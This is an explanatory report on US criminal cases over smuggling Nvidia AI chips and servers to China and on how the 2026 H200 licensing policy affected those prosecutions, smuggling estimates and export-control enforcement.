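In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company ALX Solutions, with exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The company was founded shortly after the first chip rules came out in October 2022. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Companies in Hong Kong and China, rather than the supposed recipients, paid ALX, including one payment of $1 million. Agents searched the office and found messages on the defendants' phones about using Malaysia to evade the export laws.

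In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", according to *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026). The defendant is almost certainly Geng or Yang.

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang and a broker, Willy Sun. The three allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, that company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including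 at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

During a check in August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in the buyer's storage, EconoTimes reported. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the trick. The day before a planned Commerce Department inspection in December, cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto dummies. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered inspectors' questions.

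Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). That report appeared on 10 October, but EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November. Sun must provide information and testify if prosecutors ask him to. His sentencing is set for September 2027, four months after Liaw's next court date. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Supermicro and Nvidia are not defendants.

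The newest case is against Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Justice Department announced in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that agents had arrested him on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He allegedly bought the servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about who would use them. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). One $7.6 million order of 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that a buyer in China had received them.

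An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". The allegations Kovar describes mention only a buyer based in China, so it is unclear what evidence the FBI has for this claim.

### HSI's share of the cases

| Case | Announced | Alleged value | Route | Agencies | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | BIS, FBI | One guilty plea, almost certainly in this case |
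| Tampa | November 2025 | $3.89 million wired from China | Malaysia, Thailand | HSI, DCIS, BIS | No reported plea or verdict |
| Gatekeeper | December 2025 | $160 million bought or ordered | Singapore; Canada | BIS, FBI, HSI | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men deny the charges |
| Supermicro-linked | March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | FBI, BIS | One guilty plea, one denial, one defendant at large |
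| Georgia | March 2026 | $170 million for the first order, not delivered | Thailand (planned) | BIS, DCIS, HSI, FBI | Three men charged |
| Lui | October 2026 | Over $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | FBI, DCIS and BIS officials commented | One man charged |

HSI took part in at least three of the six cases, while BIS appears in all of them and the FBI in five. HSI's cases account for only about 6 percent of the value of the chips that reached China across the six. Chips worth about $50 million arrived in Gatekeeper and perhaps $3 million in Tampa, compared with more than $800 million in the Supermicro-linked and Lui cases. This share is a crude measure of HSI's usefulness because it omits orders that were stopped, and stopping a $170 million order is a better result than prosecuting one that has already arrived.

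Prosecutors measure the cases differently, so totals across them need care. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts $974 million across four cases. That sum combines servers diverted in the Supermicro-linked case, chips that Hsu only ordered, and wire transfers in the Tampa case. It leaves out the ALX and Georgia cases.

### What the schemes have in common

In every case, someone lied about who would use the chips. In the Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles cases the buyers were American companies, while in the Georgia and Supermicro-linked cases the supposed customer was in Southeast Asia. Neither kind of sale needed a licence at the time. Malaysia appears in three of the cases, and Singapore and Thailand also appear more than once.

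The disguises were more elaborate when someone was likely to inspect the goods. ALX allegedly mislabeled a shipment, and Gatekeeper's warehouse workers covered Nvidia's name on each unit. The Supermicro-linked defendants, who had to satisfy visiting auditors, allegedly set up thousands of dummies.

Payments were harder to disguise. A freight company in Singapore has no reason to receive GPUs that a company in China has paid for, and a Malaysian shipping company has no obvious use for $176 million worth of servers. Investigators can find such mismatches by comparing bank records with export declarations. BIS and the FBI did this in the ALX case, with no publicly reported help from HSI.

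Prosecutors seldom disclose how a case began. In Gatekeeper, agents received information about the New Jersey warehouse. The ALX announcement mentions a review of export and business records but does not explain what drew attention to the company. In Georgia, the sellers became suspicious, and in the Lui case, a Malaysian official obtained what amounts to an admission. The Supermicro-linked indictment describes two inspections, but both apparently took place after most of the alleged diversion. The public record of the Tampa case does not show how the investigation began.

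### How much smuggling goes undetected

The best-known estimate of the scale of smuggling comes from a June 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect.

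The court cases add up to roughly 28,000 GPUs, not counting ALX, for which no number is public. Nearly 17,000 of them went to China in the Supermicro case, assuming each of the 2,107 servers in the audit stood for a real one with eight GPUs. Lui's $300 million would buy about 8,500 GPUs at the price he paid for the 27 servers. Gatekeeper adds perhaps 2,200 and Tampa 400.

Those chips went to China over about three years, at a rate of roughly 9,000 a year. If Grunewald and Fist's lowest figure were right, American investigators would have found nearly all the smuggling, which is hard to believe. The cases cover about 7 percent of their central estimate. The share could be considerably higher, because $2.5 billion would buy around 70,000 GPUs at Lui's price, and prosecutors have not said how many of the Supermicro servers ended up in China. Either way, one case accounts for most of the total,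 so a single further discovery could change these figures.

Prosecutors outside the United States are also bringing cases. EconoTimes reported that in August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over 130 servers containing B300 chips, which are much newer than the H200, and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China.

Nvidia argues that smuggling on this scale matters little. It told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are complex systems and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, partly agrees that schemes like Gatekeeper matter little, because he thinks they are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more that companies need to develop the most advanced models. But he says research institutes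 and military users generally run simulations on smaller clusters, for which a few thousand GPUs may be plenty. Nvidia replies that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military and would be foolish to depend on American ones.

Nvidia's technical argument applies better to loose GPUs than to the Supermicro-linked case, in which the buyers allegedly got thousands of complete servers. In early 2026, an anonymous senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and remained under export control. If that is true, smuggled or diverted chips have already helped to build an advanced model. But one unnamed official's suspicion is weak evidence, and the Reuters report does not establish how DeepSeek would have obtained the chips.

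### Checks on customers

American officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). Nvidia had earlier told The Wire China that it sells mainly to well-known partners who work with it to ensure compliance, and that it acts when it learns of an illegal shipment. In December 2025 it told Axios that millions of controlled GPUs were in use at businesses, homes and schools, and that it would work with the government and customers against "second-hand smuggling". On 30 November 2026 it announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, EconoTimes reported.

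The cases give both sides some support. In Georgia, two companies asked ordinary questions about a customer and kept 600 restricted servers out of the wrong hands. The Justice Department has not named the chip maker, and the description fits either Nvidia or its rival AMD. Nvidia can fairly object that it was several steps away from the buyer in most of the other cases. Hsu bought from Lenovo, for instance, and Grunewald argues that Nvidia is not to blame if a server builder fails to check its customers. But Nvidia chooses its partners and could require them to verify where large orders end up.

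Grunewald also told The Wire China that BIS should be able to offer informants a share of the penalty. Members of both parties introduced a bill in Congress in 2025 to encourage people to report export violations. Smuggling on this scale needs many helpers. In the Gatekeeper case, the label-changing chat group alone had 20 to 30 members, any of whom could have reported the smuggling. However, a share of the penalty is worth little if the guilty company is a shell with no assets, like Hao Global, so the reward would tempt an employee of a large manufacturer much more than a warehouse worker.

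BIS's new licence requirement for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, targets smuggling routes. If it had applied earlier, the shipments in the Tampa, ALX and Lui cases and the servers in Georgia would have needed licences for the first leg. It would not have covered the Gatekeeper goods whose declared destination was Canada, and smugglers can route goods through other countries.

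The rule also exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. American cloud companies need the exemption to equip their own data centres abroad, but Janford, Hao Global, ALX and EarthMade were also American companies. A similar front company could claim to be sending servers to its own site in Malaysia. Chinese-owned companies in the United States have already leased or sold advanced chips to others in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such deals are not necessarily illegal, but they make it harder for BIS to tell a real American buyer from a front, as it must now do before letting a shipment go without a licence.

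## Did allowing H200 sales to China undercut the prosecutions?

Allowing H200 sales complicated the Houston prosecution, but no court is publicly known to have dismissed a chip smuggling case because of it. On 8 December 2025 Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, announced Operation Gatekeeper and called Nvidia's chips "the building blocks of A.I. superiority", according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Axios quoted a statement in which he added that the country that controlled the chips would control AI and therefore the future. Hours later President Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent.

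Trump's post changed no rule, and he wrote that the Commerce Department was still "finalizing the details". Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that the post covered only one of the two chips prosecutors had emphasised, the H200. Hsu's two known orders were for 1,280 H100s and 1,600 H200s, and only the H100 order reached Hong Kong. Agents also detained A100s in New Jersey, a chip Trump did not mention either.

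### The new licensing rule

The rule that put the decision into effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers not only the H200 but also its equivalents and less advanced chips. Exporters still need a licence for all of these chips, but since 15 January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications for China case by case. It previously applied a "presumption of denial", which meant that it would normally refuse them.

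To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which it reads and writes its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a processing performance of nearly 16,000 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The H100 and A100 score no higher on either measure, so all three models in the Gatekeeper case now qualify. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not, as its B200 scores about 36,000 and 8,000.

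The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States before export. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they do.

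The shipments in Gatekeeper would have failed these conditions, because nobody can certify how a customer will use chips while hiding who the customer is. The presumption of denial also remains for re-exports, in which a company sends chips to China from another country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). So the rule did not legalise the usual smuggling routes through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

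### Few chips arrived

The new policy produced no sales for months. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell an H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had American licences in July, but deliveries were still negligible.

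By then much of the resistance came from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It began issuing its own import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August. American licences reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware noted in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

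Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by November, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the roughly $23,000 per chip that Hsu agreed to pay, that is about 100,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost nearly $14 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or perhaps the estimate is too high.

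On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. The American rule is still in place, so the shipments could resume.

### Why a looser rule does not erase an earlier violation

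Sending an H200 to China without a licence was a crime in May 2025 and still is. This is a more basic problem for the Houston defendants than any question about retroactivity. BIS has become more willing to grant licences, but nobody in the alleged scheme applied for one.

Even if BIS had abolished the licence requirement, the prosecutions could probably have continued. Under the general savings statute (1 U.S.C. § 109), repealing a law does not cancel penalties already incurred under it unless Congress expressly says so. That provision concerns statutes, and the chip controls are regulations made under a statute, but the Supreme Court dealt with a similar situation in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), a case about selling machine guns to Bolivia during a war. President Roosevelt had banned such sales by proclamation, under a resolution of Congress, and revoked the ban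 before the indictment. The Court held that prosecutors could still charge offences committed while the ban was in force. It reached the same conclusion about a wartime price regulation in *United States v. Hark* (1944).

There are exceptions. In *United States v. Chambers* (1934), the Supreme Court threw out pending liquor prosecutions because the Twenty-first Amendment had ended Prohibition and removed the constitutional basis for the law. ECRA has not lost its constitutional basis.

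Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, went further in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, saying that the Justice Department has an obligation to prosecute violations of the law as it stood. This is a little too strong, since prosecutors may drop a case and the president may pardon a defendant. A change of policy is more likely to end a chip case in one of those ways than through a ruling that the old conduct has become legal. There is no public report of either a dropped chip case or a pardon.

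### The dispute over White House records

One of the two Houston defendants has tried to use the H200 decision in his defense. His lawyers argued that records of Trump's deliberations about Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material about relaxing the controls. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not.

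Prosecutors must normally share evidence that helps the defence if the "prosecution team" holds it, which usually means the prosecutors themselves and the investigating agencies. Hoyt treated the president as part of that team, reasoning that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch that prosecutes. The defence had argued more narrowly that Trump controls this particular Justice Department so tightly that his actions are open to discovery. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the department, was not entirely surprised by the order and said the administration had "somewhat brought this upon themselves".

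The department replied that the communications were privileged and that nobody had licensed the exports at the time. On 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, Hoyt reversed himself. In one paragraph of an order postponing the trial, he found that prosecutors had met their obligations without the White House records, Bloomberg Law reported. That removed the immediate threat of dismissal. There appears to be no public ruling on whether jurors may hear about the H200 decision, and none in any other chip case that depends on it.

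### Intent, the jury and the sentence

The records would probably have been of little use in establishing intent. Prosecutors must show that Yuan knew his conduct was unlawful when he allegedly joined the conspiracy in May 2025. Trump's announcement came more than six months later, and private White House discussions could not have influenced Yuan unless he knew about them. If Yuan had seen public signs in early 2025 that the controls were about to loosen, his lawyers could argue that he was confused about the law. But the false labels and invented customers suggest that people in the network thought they had something to hide, though prosecutors still have to prove what each defendant knew.

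The decision could do more damage in front of a jury. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the chips were dangerous, because harm to national security is not an element of the offences. But they will want to explain why the case matters, and the defence could respond that the president has since approved the sale of the same model. Aaron Zelinsky, another former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls". Cannon suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that Trump's comments had not changed the policy in force at the time. Prosecutors could also say less about AI supremacy and concentrate on the lies.

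At sentencing, a judge has more freedom to consider harm. The federal guidelines, which judges must consult but need not follow, set a starting level of 26 for evading "national security controls" and 14 for most other export offences. For a first offender, level 26 means 63 to 78 months in prison and level 14 means 15 to 21 months, before adjustments such as credit for a guilty plea. BIS's regulations list the chip controls under "regional stability", so a defendant could ask for the lower level. Prosecutors would answer that BIS has always justified the controls on national security grounds.

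Hsu could argue that his H200s threatened American security less than prosecutors claimed, since the government later licensed the same chip for ten Chinese companies. This is a reasonable argument for some leniency, but it is weaker for chips that went to unknown users, because the government licensed sales only to buyers it had approved. No public filing shows that Hsu has made this argument.

Prosecutors have kept bringing chip cases. They announced three of the six known cases after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Two defendants outside Houston have also pleaded guilty since then, which they would have been less likely to do if his announcement had given them a good defence.

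Cases that never reached a prosecutor are harder to assess. In December 2026, insiders alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). One source said cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators there reportedly turned to the FBI. If true, this undercut enforcement more than anything that has happened in the Houston courtroom, but it would not show that the H200 decision was the cause.

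### The arguments about the sales

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales in the bureau's announcement, saying that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" under controlled conditions. The argument for the sales is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and that Nvidia will earn money that might otherwise go to Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing's behaviour gives this argument some support, because in turning away better chips to protect its own industry, it seems to share the view that buying them would make it dependent.

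Eight Senate Democrats replied that the H200 is "vastly more capable than anything China can make" and that selling it would squander America's main advantage in AI. They cited DeepSeek, which had said that its lack of advanced American chips was the biggest obstacle to competing with American companies. On this view, it matters little that Nvidia has newer chips, because an older one can still be far better than the Chinese alternative. Deliveries in 2026 were too small to do the damage the senators feared, largely because of Beijing. The American licences could have allowed as many as a million chips, up to 100,000 for each of ten approved buyers.

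Both sides' arguments are compatible with prosecuting smugglers. Rostoum told CyberScoop that even someone who supports sales to China should want to prosecute smuggling, because black-market chips go to unknown users. Her argument is persuasive, since the tests, volume limits and customer checks accomplish little if a buyer can avoid them, along with the 25 percent tariff, by paying someone to relabel boxes in New Jersey. But when Ganjei presented the case in December 2025, he stressed the danger of China having the chips at all, which is much harder to reconcile with licensed sales.

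### Has smuggling moved to newer chips?

Legal sales could have reduced demand for smuggled H200s, as The Wire China suggested in early 2026. This was unlikely before August, when the first licensed chips arrived. The American cases cannot show whether it happened afterwards, because they involve shipments made before Trump's announcement.

Smugglers were interested in newer chips well before the H200 decision. The servers that the Supermicro-linked defendants allegedly diverted contained B200s as well as H200s, according to Dennis, and much of the alleged diversion took place in the spring of 2025. The Taiwanese case over servers with B300s, an even newer Blackwell chip, and the anonymous official's suspicion about DeepSeek also suggest this interest. Smugglers now have an obvious reason to prefer Blackwell chips, since Chinese companies cannot buy them legally, but there is no good evidence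 that the H200 decision increased the existing trade in them.

Some Chinese use of Blackwell may not involve smuggling. Technopolis News claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on these chips, but doesn't explain what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. Chinese companies could rent computing power there without moving a chip across a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to close this route in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 19 November, advanced chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

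If the rule works, Chinese companies that have been renting Blackwell chips abroad will have more reason to smuggle them. Nvidia's halt could also revive demand for smuggled H200s. The chips in Hong Kong are another possible source, because their owners cannot easily use them there and other Chinese companies want them. Reselling them to a company the licence does not cover would require a new one, which BIS would normally refuse. There are no public reports of such sales.
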